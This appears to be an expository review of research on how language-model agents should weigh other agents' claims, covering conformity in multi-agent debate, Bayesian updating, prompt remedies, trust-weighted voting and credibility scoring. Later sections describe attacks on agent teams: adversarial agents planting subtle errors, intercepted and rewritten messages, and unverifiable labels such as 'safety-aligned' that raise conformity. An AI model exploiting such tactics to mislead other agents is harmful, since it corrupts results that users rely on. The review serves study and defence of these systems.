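# Methods for Calibrating Language-Model Agents' Skepticism Toward Other Agents

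## How much should an agent trust what another agent says?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is such a model with a task and the means to act on it, such as running code, searching files or calling other programs. It reads the results and chooses its next step. A multi-agent system joins several agents, so each one reads some text that another wrote. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets a supervisor agent coordinate specialised ones. The premise of these systems is that agents that divide the work, exchange evidence and challenge one another can catch mistakes that a single agent would miss. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets out this premise and then examines how it fails.

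Suppose a coding agent rewrites the function that computes due dates in a billing program. A testing agent runs the tests and reports that the leap-year test fails. The coding agent did not watch the test run. The report may be accurate, or the testing agent may have tested an old copy of the file or misread the log. The testing agent is a peer, meaning another language-model agent whose messages an agent reads while doing its own task. Its report is peer input, a term that covers any answer, argument, report or request from a peer.

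Researchers mostly study such exchanges in a simpler setting called multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) traces the procedure to 2023 work by Du and colleagues. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a typical version with three rounds. In the first round, each agent sees only the question and its own instructions, and writes an answer with an explanation. In the second, it also sees its earlier text and everything the others wrote, and answers again. The third round works the same way. Because the questions have known answers, an experimenter can tell for every agent and every round whether reading the others' answers helped or hurt, which is harder to do for the billing program.

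### Two ways to go wrong

A coding agent can rewrite a correct function if it believes another agent's false report of a failed test, or leave a bug in the code if it rejects a true one.

People usually worry about the first error, accepting a false claim. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how it can grow along a chain of agents. One agent makes a small mistake, the next takes it as a premise where a human colleague might have stopped to check it, and the mistake gets larger at every step. But recorded debates contain both this error and the second, rejecting a true claim. Pitre and colleagues had agents built on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) debate questions from finance, medicine, ethics and other fields, then compared the majority's answer in the first round with the group's final answer. In 40.6% of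 debates the group began with a wrong majority and ended wrong; in 20.7% it began wrong and recovered. Agents that began with the correct answer but in the minority persuaded the group in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. Each of those failures can contain both errors, since the majority rejected a true claim and the minority may then have accepted a false one. The rates varied widely by subject. The correct minority failed to persuade the group in about 29% of the ethics debates and under 2% of the medical ones.

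Measuring the two errors separately requires knowing what the agent would have answered alone. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, therefore asked each model every question first without peers, and then again with a message reporting that several peers had unanimously given a particular answer. When the model had been right alone, the scripted peers gave a wrong answer. Resistance is the share of these cases in which the model keeps its correct answer, and conformity is the share in which it switches to the peers' wrong answer. When the model had been wrong alone, the peers gave the correct answer, and receptivity is the share of these cases in which the model adopts it. Resistance and conformity do not quite add up to 100%, because in 2–9% of the cases where the model had been right alone, it gives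 a third answer or declines to answer.

A score on one error alone can't show that an agent has the balance right. An agent that never yields has perfect Resistance and zero conformity, and it would pass any test in which the peers are always wrong. But its Receptivity is also zero, so it gains nothing from reading its peers. An agent that always yields has the opposite scores. An agent that yields at random half the time gets 50% on each, and changing how often it yields can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 100%, whatever the peers wrote. So an intervention that raises Resistance and lowers Receptivity by the same amount may have only made the agent yield less often. The amount by which the two scores together exceed 100% reflects the agent's ability to tell right peers from wrong ones.

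Real models behave partly like the coin. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) varied models' prior trust in their peers on a 0–100 scale. Raising trust from 0 to 100 cut one model's resistance to opposing peers from 73.6 to 51.2, but increased its rate of useful answer changes only from 67.1 to 72.5.

How readily an agent should yield also depends on how often its peers are right, which the two scores don't measure. Take an agent with 75% Resistance and 60% Receptivity, about what Hussain and Nielbo measured on average for broad-knowledge questions before they tried any remedy. Assume for simplicity that these scores stay fixed and that one side is correct in every disagreement. If the agent is the correct side in 90% of disagreements, it ends up right in 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 60% = 73.5% of them, compared with 90% if it had ignored its peers. If it is the correct side in only 30%, it ends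 up right in 64.5%, compared with 70% if it had always copied them. Its mixed policy beats both alternatives only when it is the correct side in about 35% to 71% of disagreements.

People have the same problem with one another. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans stand to gain immensely from communication, that it also exposes them to misinformation, and that a set of mental mechanisms keeps the gains ahead of the risk. They see no failsafe way to filter out all misinformation without also losing some accurate information. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust. For example, pedestrians on a crowded street trust strangers not to walk into them while still watching where the strangers are going. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that an agent that depends on communication cannot protect itself by becoming uniformly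 harder to persuade, because it would then reject useful information along with misinformation.

The alternative is calibrated trust, which means relying on a peer as much as the evidence about its claim and its reliability warrants. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines this more strictly as choosing whichever option has the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task: relying on a partner, checking its work or helping it. Costs matter because the probability that a claim is true doesn't determine what the agent should do. A claim that is 95% likely to be true may still deserve a check if acting on it wrongly would delete a customer's records. And checking a very doubtful claim is pointless if the result wouldn't change what the agent does.

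### How far to move

For the belief itself there is an exact answer, provided one has the numbers. It comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds: the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. An agent that is 70% sure of something has odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. For a question with two options, A and B, the rule reads:

odds of A after the message = odds of A before it × (chance of this message if A is right ÷ chance of this message if B is right)

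Suppose the agent is 70% sure of A, and a peer that is right 80% of the time answers B. The peer would give this answer 20% of the time if A is right and 80% of the time if B is right. Its answer is therefore a quarter as likely if A is right as if B is right (0.2 ÷ 0.8), which lowers the odds of A from 2.33 to 0.58. That is a probability of about 37% (0.58 ÷ 1.58), so the agent should switch to B.

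The other rows below start from the same 70%.

| Who answers B | Odds of A multiply by | Confidence in A afterwards | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, right 80% of the time | 1/4 | 37% | B |
| One peer, right 60% of the time | 2/3 | 61% | A |
| Three independent peers, each right 60% of the time | 8/27 | 41% | B |
| Three copies of one peer, right 60% of the time | 2/3 | 61% | A |

With two options and a single peer, the rule amounts to following the agent or the peer, whichever is more likely to be right. A 60% peer that answers B should lower the agent's confidence in A but not change its answer. Each additional independent peer that answers B multiplies the odds of A by another two thirds, so two peers bring A down to 51% and a third makes B more likely. If the peers are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no evidence, because when A is right,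 the chance that all three answer B is the same 40% as the chance that one does.

Some systems do this arithmetic explicitly. *Belief Engine* (2026) stores a debating agent's opinion as a number outside the language model and updates it in log-odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. One setting controls how much new evidence counts, and another controls how firmly the agent holds its starting opinion.

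Without correction, models can depart far from the rule. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same set-up as the example. They asked a model two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then gave it a second opinion from a fictitious model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants when the advice contradicted its answer, and about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. When an adviser with a stated accuracy of 60% disagreed, Gemma usually abandoned its answer unless its confidence exceeded 92%. Under the rule, that threshold is 60%. The agent in the example, at 70% confidence, should therefore stay with A, but Gemma would usually have switched.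 At any confidence below 77%, Gemma usually switched even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question.

Those thresholds come from trials that hid the model's first answer from it. When the experimenters left that answer visible, Gemma gave way to opposing advice in 39% of trials, compared with 85% when it was hidden, and its confidence in the answer rose by about 21 points with no new evidence. One small change in the text a model sees can therefore push it from too much deference towards too much stubbornness, though the models tested are old and newer ones may do better.

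### What an agent needs to know

The rule takes three inputs, and a working agent seldom has any of them to hand.

One is the agent's own reliability. If the agent in the example is right 70% of the time but is 90% confident, it will still give A a 69% probability after the peer with 80% reliability answers B, so it will keep an answer it should drop.

An agent also has to estimate how reliable the peer is. If it treats the peer that is right 80% of the time as one that is right 60% of the time, it remains 61% confident in A when it should be 37% confident. Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share what it knows. An informant can meet both conditions on one topic and fail on another, so a single score per peer is a rough measure. Hussain and Nielbo observe that research on multi-agent debate typically assumes benevolence.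 That assumption fails if an attacker controls one of the agents.

The last is the independence of the peers. Sperber and colleagues argue that a widely shared idea gives people good reason for belief only if those who share it arrived at it independently. Agents on a team may not be independent, since a designer can build the whole team from copies of one model. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, same-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from a mistake. The researchers suggest that such agents coordinate easily and share blind spots, which is consistent with the pattern but not proven by it. A team whose errors coincide only some of the time falls between the last two rows of the table. The table also assumes that the peer's errors are independent of the agent's own. If the testing agent runs on the same model as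 the coding agent, its approval of the code is weaker evidence than its track record would suggest.

So far each message has counted only as a vote, which limits what agents can gain from it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a result by Choi and colleagues (2025) for agents that only shift their beliefs according to their neighbours' answers. If an agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs, its expected belief after the next round is unchanged. This property, called a martingale, means that discussion changes individual agents' beliefs without making the correct answer more likely on average. Hu and colleagues (2025) have proved that under other conditions debate does beat a majority vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step that real agents can take, in which they privately criticise what they have read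 from their peers. If that criticism favours the truth, beliefs drift towards the correct answer.

Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). If a testing agent reports only that a leap-year test fails, the coding agent can trust the report only as much as it trusts the testing agent. If the report also includes the command, the output and the line number, the coding agent can run the test again, and the testing agent's reliability hardly matters.

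### The families of method

Each of the methods that researchers have proposed estimates one or more of the three quantities, or tries to do without them.

- Instructions in the agent's prompt direct it to doubt its peers or to think before it yields.
- Trust weights are numbers that set how much each agent's answer counts in a combined one; *SVR-MAD* (2026) bases them on how often an agent keeps its answer through debate.
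- Stated confidence attaches a probability to each answer, which helps if answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time.
- Evidence rules withhold belief from a claim until it comes with material that the reader can inspect.
- Cross-checks put a claim before another agent, preferably one that makes different mistakes.
- Signed records let a party other than the claimant vouch for what happened.
- Training changes the model itself, so that it holds out against bad arguments and accepts good ones.
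- Limits on spread control which agents a claim reaches and how much it sways them; *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) regulates how far each agent consults each peer.

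## Does telling an agent to be skeptical work?

The easiest way to make an agent more skeptical is to tell it to be skeptical in the prompt. This helps it keep some correct answers when its peers are wrong. But in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, it also made models reject correct answers from their peers, and on most questions this loss was larger than the gain.

The study tested 23 open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. GPQA has 427 much harder multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions without answer options, so the model has to produce the name, date or number itself. Each model first answered alone. It was then given the questions again with answers from four other AI assistants ("The answer is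 A", "I believe it is A") and had to answer immediately, with a single letter on the multiple-choice sets.

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the assistants' lines themselves, so that only the peers' claims changed for a given question. They ran 19 conditions: the model alone, five strengths of pressure from wrong peers, one check with right peers, and six remedies, each tested with both wrong peers (to measure Resistance) and right peers (to measure Receptivity).

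### How often a wrong group wins

The table gives conformity in percent, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the peers wrote | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, plainly stated | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

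When the models abandoned a correct answer under a unanimous group, they switched to the peers' answer in 84% to 89% of cases, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the errors. Lucky guesses somewhat inflate the rates at which models abandoned correct answers, since models give up guesses more easily. But among correct answers that had survived one wrong peer, which were less likely to be guesses, four peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

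Models conformed more when more peers were wrong. Peers that claimed to be absolutely certain persuaded less than peers that simply gave the answer, on all three sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had found the opposite effect of confidence. In four model families at 7 to 9 billion parameters, confident phrasings ("I am sure it is Kings") consistently raised conformity above neutral ones. The two studies used different models and wording, so the effect of a confident tone remains an open question.

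Models conformed slightly more when an answer came with a one-line reason than when it was simply stated, by 2.1 points on MMLU. The reason was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which gives no evidence for it. The effect is weak, since the reason raised conformity in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA. A real argument might have a much larger effect.

Models also varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7%. Across the pool, conformity was almost uncorrelated with model size, measured as the number of parameters used for each answer. More accurate models conformed less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), and the correlation between accuracy and conformity was much stronger across subjects (−0.92). On SimpleQA, models yielded more often when the answer was a number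 or a date than when it was a person's name. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that conformity is highest where a model cannot check its answer for itself. The MMLU correlations with accuracy fit this explanation, but accuracy is only a proxy for the ability to check, and it predicted little on SimpleQA, where hardly any model scored well.

An earlier paper, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), found the opposite effect of size, with larger models in a family being more independent. This could be because larger models in the same family usually also know more.

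A group can also sway today's most capable models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled each blank 100 times to measure how often it used each word. It then chose between two words after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it used less often. With ten participants, the share of choices going to the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes used that word on its own. The share rose by 30 points for a close synonym the model had never used, and did not rise for a word with a clearly different meaning. Several words can fit a blank, so agreeing with the group is not an error here, and the experiment gives neither a Resistance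 nor a Receptivity score. The results suggest that a group sways these models when they have little reason to prefer one answer.

### Five remedies

Four of the remedies that Hussain and Nielbo tested come from the two earlier papers.

Zhu and colleagues proposed Devil's Advocate, which adds a peer that gives a wrong answer different from the others'. The idea comes from research on human groups, in which a single dissenter makes it easier for others to disagree. It cut conformity markedly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and less in two models that already conformed little. They also proposed Question Distillation, which replaces the list of peers' answers with one line, such as "all previous participants chose B", because they had found that the repeated answers in the prompt strongly influenced Llama 3's answer. For factual questions, they tested only those the model had answered correctly alone,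 so the tests could not show whether either method did harm when the peers were right.

Weng and colleagues built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning problems. In four of its five set-ups, six scripted peers answer before the model does. In the fifth, Raw, the model answers alone. Correct Guidance and Wrong Guidance have a single round, in which the peers answer correctly in the first and incorrectly in the second. In Trust, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. In Doubt, they get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

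Averaged over the five models tested in BenchForm, seeing peers answer incorrectly led a model to miss 23.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The figure was 31.3% when the wrong peers had a good record, and 47.2% in the Doubt condition, where peers with a bad record endorsed the correct answer. BenchForm counts the Doubt errors as conformity, but they look much more like excessive distrust.

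This paper's two remedies are Empowered Persona, which replaces the standard "helpful assistant" instruction with one describing an independent thinker, and Reflection, which asks the model to double-check its answer. BenchForm scores independence as the share of questions a model answers correctly alone that it also gets right in both the Trust and Doubt set-ups. The persona raised this score from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B, and Reflection raised it to 68.5%. Reflection helped Qwen2 72B much less. In the Trust set-up, that model lost more of its correct answers with Reflection (45.0%, up from 30.5%) because it tended to drop its first answer and join the majority.

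In these results, the persona prompts also had a drawback because they made models less likely to follow correct guidance. Weng and colleagues reported this decrease as one of four drops in conformity rates, though they warned that a prompt should encourage critical thinking without excessive skepticism.

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the fifth remedy, Anchored Reconsideration, to avoid that problem. It tells the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only if it can name a specific reason why the others are right and it is wrong. Of the five, it comes closest to describing calibrated trust.

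### The trade

Each cell below gives the change in Resistance, then the change in Receptivity, in percentage points compared with no remedy. The last row shows a different kind of remedy, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
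| Empowered Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

Reflection protects correct answers best but has the largest drawback. On MMLU it raises Resistance by 7.9 points and lowers Receptivity by 15.3. Devil's Advocate has little effect, and on MMLU it lowered Resistance in 14 of the 23 models. One dissenter with the correct answer helped much more, reducing conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA. Disagreement among peers seems to help mainly when one of them has the right answer.

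On a plot of Resistance against Receptivity, the five remedies and the untreated models lie close to a single downward-sloping line for each question set, which Hussain and Nielbo call the Resistance–Receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation between the points on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Each line is based on only six points, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and within all of them on the other two sets, so averaging did not create the pattern.

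A model that must answer at once has only its own inclination and the peers' assertion to go on. Four wrong peers write the same lines as four right peers, apart from the answer. An instruction to rely more on oneself applies in both cases because it doesn't help the model tell them apart. Even Anchored Reconsideration falls on the line. It asks for a specific reason, but the peers gave none, and the model had no room to work one out because it had to reply with a single letter.

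Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with its peers. If we again assume that the scores stay fixed and that one side is correct in every disagreement, Reflection beats doing nothing on MMLU only when the agent is right in more than about 66% of disagreements. Above 72%, the agent would do better still by ignoring its peers altogether. Between those rates, Reflection is the best of these options, by about one point at most. A designer would need to know the agent's rate quite precisely to benefit from the instruction, and could use such precise knowledge in a better way.

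The line may not hold in general. Hussain and Nielbo tested each remedy in only one wording, and nobody knows how much a paraphrase would change the results. This matters most for Question Distillation. The original version removes the repetition, but Hussain and Nielbo left all four peer answers in place and added a sentence telling the model to ignore the peers' framing. The original version has therefore not been tested with peers who are right. Their models also answered in a single pass, while Reflection, as Weng and colleagues designed it, takes an extra turn.

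*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that answered a question, read answers from six simulated peers, answered again and then reconsidered. Reconsidering cut the share of correct answers lost to unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected by unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. The gain was slightly larger than the loss, a better tradeoff than in the single-pass test. Mostly, the models went back to their first answers.

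Some prompts may help agents resist false information without making them reject true information, because they tell the agent something about the source, such as an adviser's motives. One possible example is a sentence warning agents that supplied material may be unreliable. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this warning recovered part of the accuracy lost to false passages and did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passages were true.

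### When reasoning beats the trade

In the sixth remedy, the model sees the same four peers but reasons step by step before it answers, using up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). This reasoning gives it evidence that does not come from the peers and, if sound, supports the peers who are right over those who are wrong.

Across all of MMLU, reasoning raised Resistance and Receptivity only slightly, and neither gain was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then split the 57 subjects into 20 whose answers a person can typically work out, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that depend on recall, such as history and law. In the first group, reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. In the recall subjects, it had little effect on either (+0.9 and −1.3). No other remedy in the study improved both scores.

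On GPQA and SimpleQA, results with reasoning fell back onto the line. SimpleQA answers can't be derived. On GPQA, where they can, these models averaged only 36.9%, against 25% for guessing, so most of the derivations they attempted probably failed and provided no evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo drew the split after seeing the results, which is a common way to find patterns that aren't there. They gave their written criterion to a rater who knew nothing of the study, and the rater agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects. The effect also appeared in both halves when they divided the subjects in two. These checks suggest the split is consistent, but only a new set of questions could confirm the result. The gain in Receptivity is also quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 19.2 points.

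The Receptivity gain may also come only from better problem solving, with no improvement in judging what peers claim. The models gave their solo answers instantly, and none of the 19 conditions had them reason without peers. A model that first answers wrongly and then works out the correct answer therefore counts as receptive, even though it might have found that answer without peers. The gain is still useful to someone running the system.

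Qu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from reasoning. With step-by-step prompting, models gave up 36.5% of their correct answers when peers were wrong, down from 63.9%, but they also became less likely to accept correct answers from peers, even though several of the seven question sets were logic puzzles. One difference is that these models also reasoned before seeing the peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model that has written an argument for a wrong answer keeps following it. Their models were also small, so many of those arguments may have been bad.

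This matters for Hussain and Nielbo's recommendation that an agent derive the answer itself, where it can, before seeing its peers' answers. The derivation gives the agent independent evidence, but if it is wrong, the agent may then be harder to correct. An external check, such as running the disputed leap-year test, avoids part of the problem because its outcome does not depend on how well the agent reasons. Hussain and Nielbo predict, but haven't tested, that looking up a document or calling a tool would lift an agent above the line even on questions where reasoning does not.

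### Labels that change the answer

Like instructions, a description of the peers in an agent's prompt can shift how far the agent yields to them, even when the description has no bearing on whether they are right.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. With no labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group. The two labelled rates are averages over three kinds of group: AI or human, same or different model family, and a meaningless assignment to Group Blue or Group Green. The rate fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the peers were assigned to the other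 color group. Labelling the peers as human, also an outside group, made no significant difference.

A group's colour has nothing to do with whether its answer is right, though a model that resists outsiders may look appropriately careful. Soffer and colleagues used only questions the models had answered correctly, with majorities that were always wrong, so their design measures how often models accept a wrong answer but not how often they reject a right one. A model that discounts Group Green when the group is wrong very likely also discounts it when the group is right.

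They also added one peer with the correct answer. If that peer belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, nothing changed. If the wrong majority was the model's own group and the correct peer was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4%. Hussain and Nielbo's unlabelled dissenter reduced conformity, which suggests that a correct voice can help or hurt depending on how the system introduces it. This is a problem for teams built from several companies' models, where the agent that catches a mistake may well carry a different label from the rest.

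Reasoning helped here too, halving conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority to 6.7%. On average, it also removed the significant differences between conformity to own-group and other-group majorities, though small differences remained for the colours.

Claims of good standing influenced models more than group membership did. Describing peers who gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing them as lacking that credential lowered it to 6.2%. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect with job titles. As the number of peers with titles such as "team leader" rose from one to five, models shifted towards those peers' answer by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. In both experiments, the credential was a few words of text that any peer could have written about itself, and the models could not check it. Soffer and colleagues therefore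 recommend that agents commit to an answer before they see their peers' answers, and that systems weight each contribution by the evidence for it and authenticate identities outside the model.

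## Can agents' answers be weighted by how reliable each agent is?

If a system knows how often each agent is right, it can use trust weights to count some agents' answers for more than others'. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for independent voters in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out their result. On a question with two options, a voter that is right with probability p should get the weight

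w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The system adds up the weights behind each option and picks the option with the larger total. This is Bayes' rule again, in log-odds.

Three agents that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If their votes count equally, the group is right when at least two of them are right. All three are right 32.4% of the time, the strong agent and exactly one weak agent 43.2%, and only the two weak agents 3.6%, for a total of 79%. With the weights, the two weak agents have 0.81 between them and can never outvote the strong one. The group therefore always gives the strong agent's answer and is right 90% of the time, which is the best this team can do.

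The most accurate agent doesn't always decide a weighted vote. Six agents that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to overrule the 90% agent if they all agree on a different answer. If three agents have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, any two outweigh the third, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as an equal one.

On two-option questions, a voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A voter that is right less often gets a negative weight, which means the system counts its vote for the other option. With this weighting, an agent that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, and a saboteur that always answers wrongly reveals the correct answer.

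For more than two options, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives a similar weight, ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), where K is the number of options and p is the agent's accuracy. The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. An agent that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions gets a weight of 0.69, because it does better than guessing. The paper also proves that equal voting is best when all the agents are equally accurate. A team of identical copies of one model therefore gains nothing from trust weights unless the copies differ in some way, such as having different information or one being controlled by an attacker.

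### What the rule takes for granted

The weighting rule requires each agent's accuracy, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) estimates from training questions with known answers. The estimate is rough when there are few questions, and an agent that answered ten out of ten correctly would get an infinite weight.

The rule also assumes the agents make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is substantially more common among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. If three agents tend to make the same mistake, adding up their weights counts one piece of evidence three times.

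*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much weighting can help in that situation. It compared the majority vote of nine models labeling text with what nine independent judges would achieve, then tested three other ways of combining the votes, including weights based on each judge's measured accuracy and weights chosen to cancel out shared errors. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap, and on three of the four datasets the best single judge beat every combination. Picking judges from different model families didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different ones, a smaller difference than *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports.

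A designer can drop the independence assumption and learn the weights from data, but then the weights no longer measure each agent's reliability. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted weights for 15 models, and nine of the weights were negative. The weights correlated with how much a model's errors differed from those of the others (a rank correlation of 0.48), but were almost unrelated to how well the model performed alone (−0.08). A mediocre model that makes unusual mistakes can contribute more to a group than a better model whose answers duplicate the others'.

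### Credibility learned on the job

Most agents arrive without a measured accuracy. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, therefore built a system that learns the weights while it works:

1. Every agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. The agents answer a question, and in most versions they read some of the others' answers and may revise their own.
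2. The system combines the answers in one of two ways. It can convert each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together), average the embeddings with the credibility scores as weights, and return the answer nearest to that average, the centroid. Or it can put the answers and the scores into the prompt of a coordinator, another language model that writes the final answer.
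3. A judge model grades the final answer with a reward between −1 and 1. The system also estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer.
4. It multiplies each agent's score by 1 + (learning rate × contribution × reward).

If the learning rate is 0.2 and an agent's score and contribution are both 0.5, its score rises to 0.55 after a fully correct answer and falls to 0.45 after a fully wrong one.

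When the agents don't talk to one another, an agent's contribution is its Shapley value, the average change in reward when its answer is added to each possible subset of the other answers. When the agents do talk, computing this would take far too many runs, so the judge reads the conversation and estimates the contributions. Oddly, with Shapley values, the published formula can lower an agent's score for a correct answer. If the team fails, an agent whose correct answer would have improved the result has a positive contribution, which the formula multiplies by a negative reward.

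The system also weights the average by the scores directly, without the logarithm. If the scores matched the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and the system simply added them up, the two weak agents would outvote the strong one by 1.2 to 0.9, and the group's accuracy would be back at 79%. The scores also can't be negative, so the system can learn to ignore an agent that lies, but it can't count that agent's answer as evidence against the answer.

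Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents built on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversaries instructed to slip in subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5%. Llama 3.2 gained 20 points on the same problems, reaching 43%, when the agents worked in a chain ordered by credibility. The scores also improved results in nearly all the other comparisons, though Mistral lost 7 points on open research questions in the chain.

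They also varied the number of adversaries from one to four on mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU. Accuracy with credibility scores stayed at about 31% however many there were, and the other methods never got above 24%. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so the test mainly shows a weak team doing slightly better than chance.

Plain majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even when three of the five agents were adversaries. This was partly because the adversaries occasionally dropped their wrong answers after the discussion, so wrong votes weren't always the majority. Ebrahimi and colleagues also blame the judge, which made mistakes when dividing credit for a chain of mathematical reasoning. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the best team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, which even GPT-4o mini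 graded badly, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved at most 16%.

A better judge would fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it might then be simpler to give the judge the task. This objection is weaker where checking is much easier than solving, as in programming, where a test suite can grade code without being able to write it.

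### Reading trust from attention

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, tried to judge a message without waiting for its sender to build a track record. Their method uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences a language model's next one. Each layer of a model has several attention heads that do this separately. The researchers found that untrustworthy messages tend to draw more attention than harmless ones, and that different heads respond to different faults.

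The researchers built a dataset of over 20,000 messages. Some are harmless, and each of the others breaks exactly one of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality. For every message, they recorded how strongly each head of Llama 3.1 8B attended to it, averaged over the layers, and they trained a logistic regression classifier for each standard. If a classifier's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message. If the factual score falls in an uncertain range, the system checks the claim using Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google Search.

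In teams of four to six agents under four kinds of attack, the system caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages. Asking a model to rate each message caught 50% to 68%, which suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal malicious messages that its written ratings miss. When an intruder intercepted and rewrote messages between agents, the system cut the attack's success rate from 74–95% to 14–25%. It weakened the other attacks less. For example, on physics questions in a fully connected team, injected errors raised the error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%, and the system reduced it to 49.1%.

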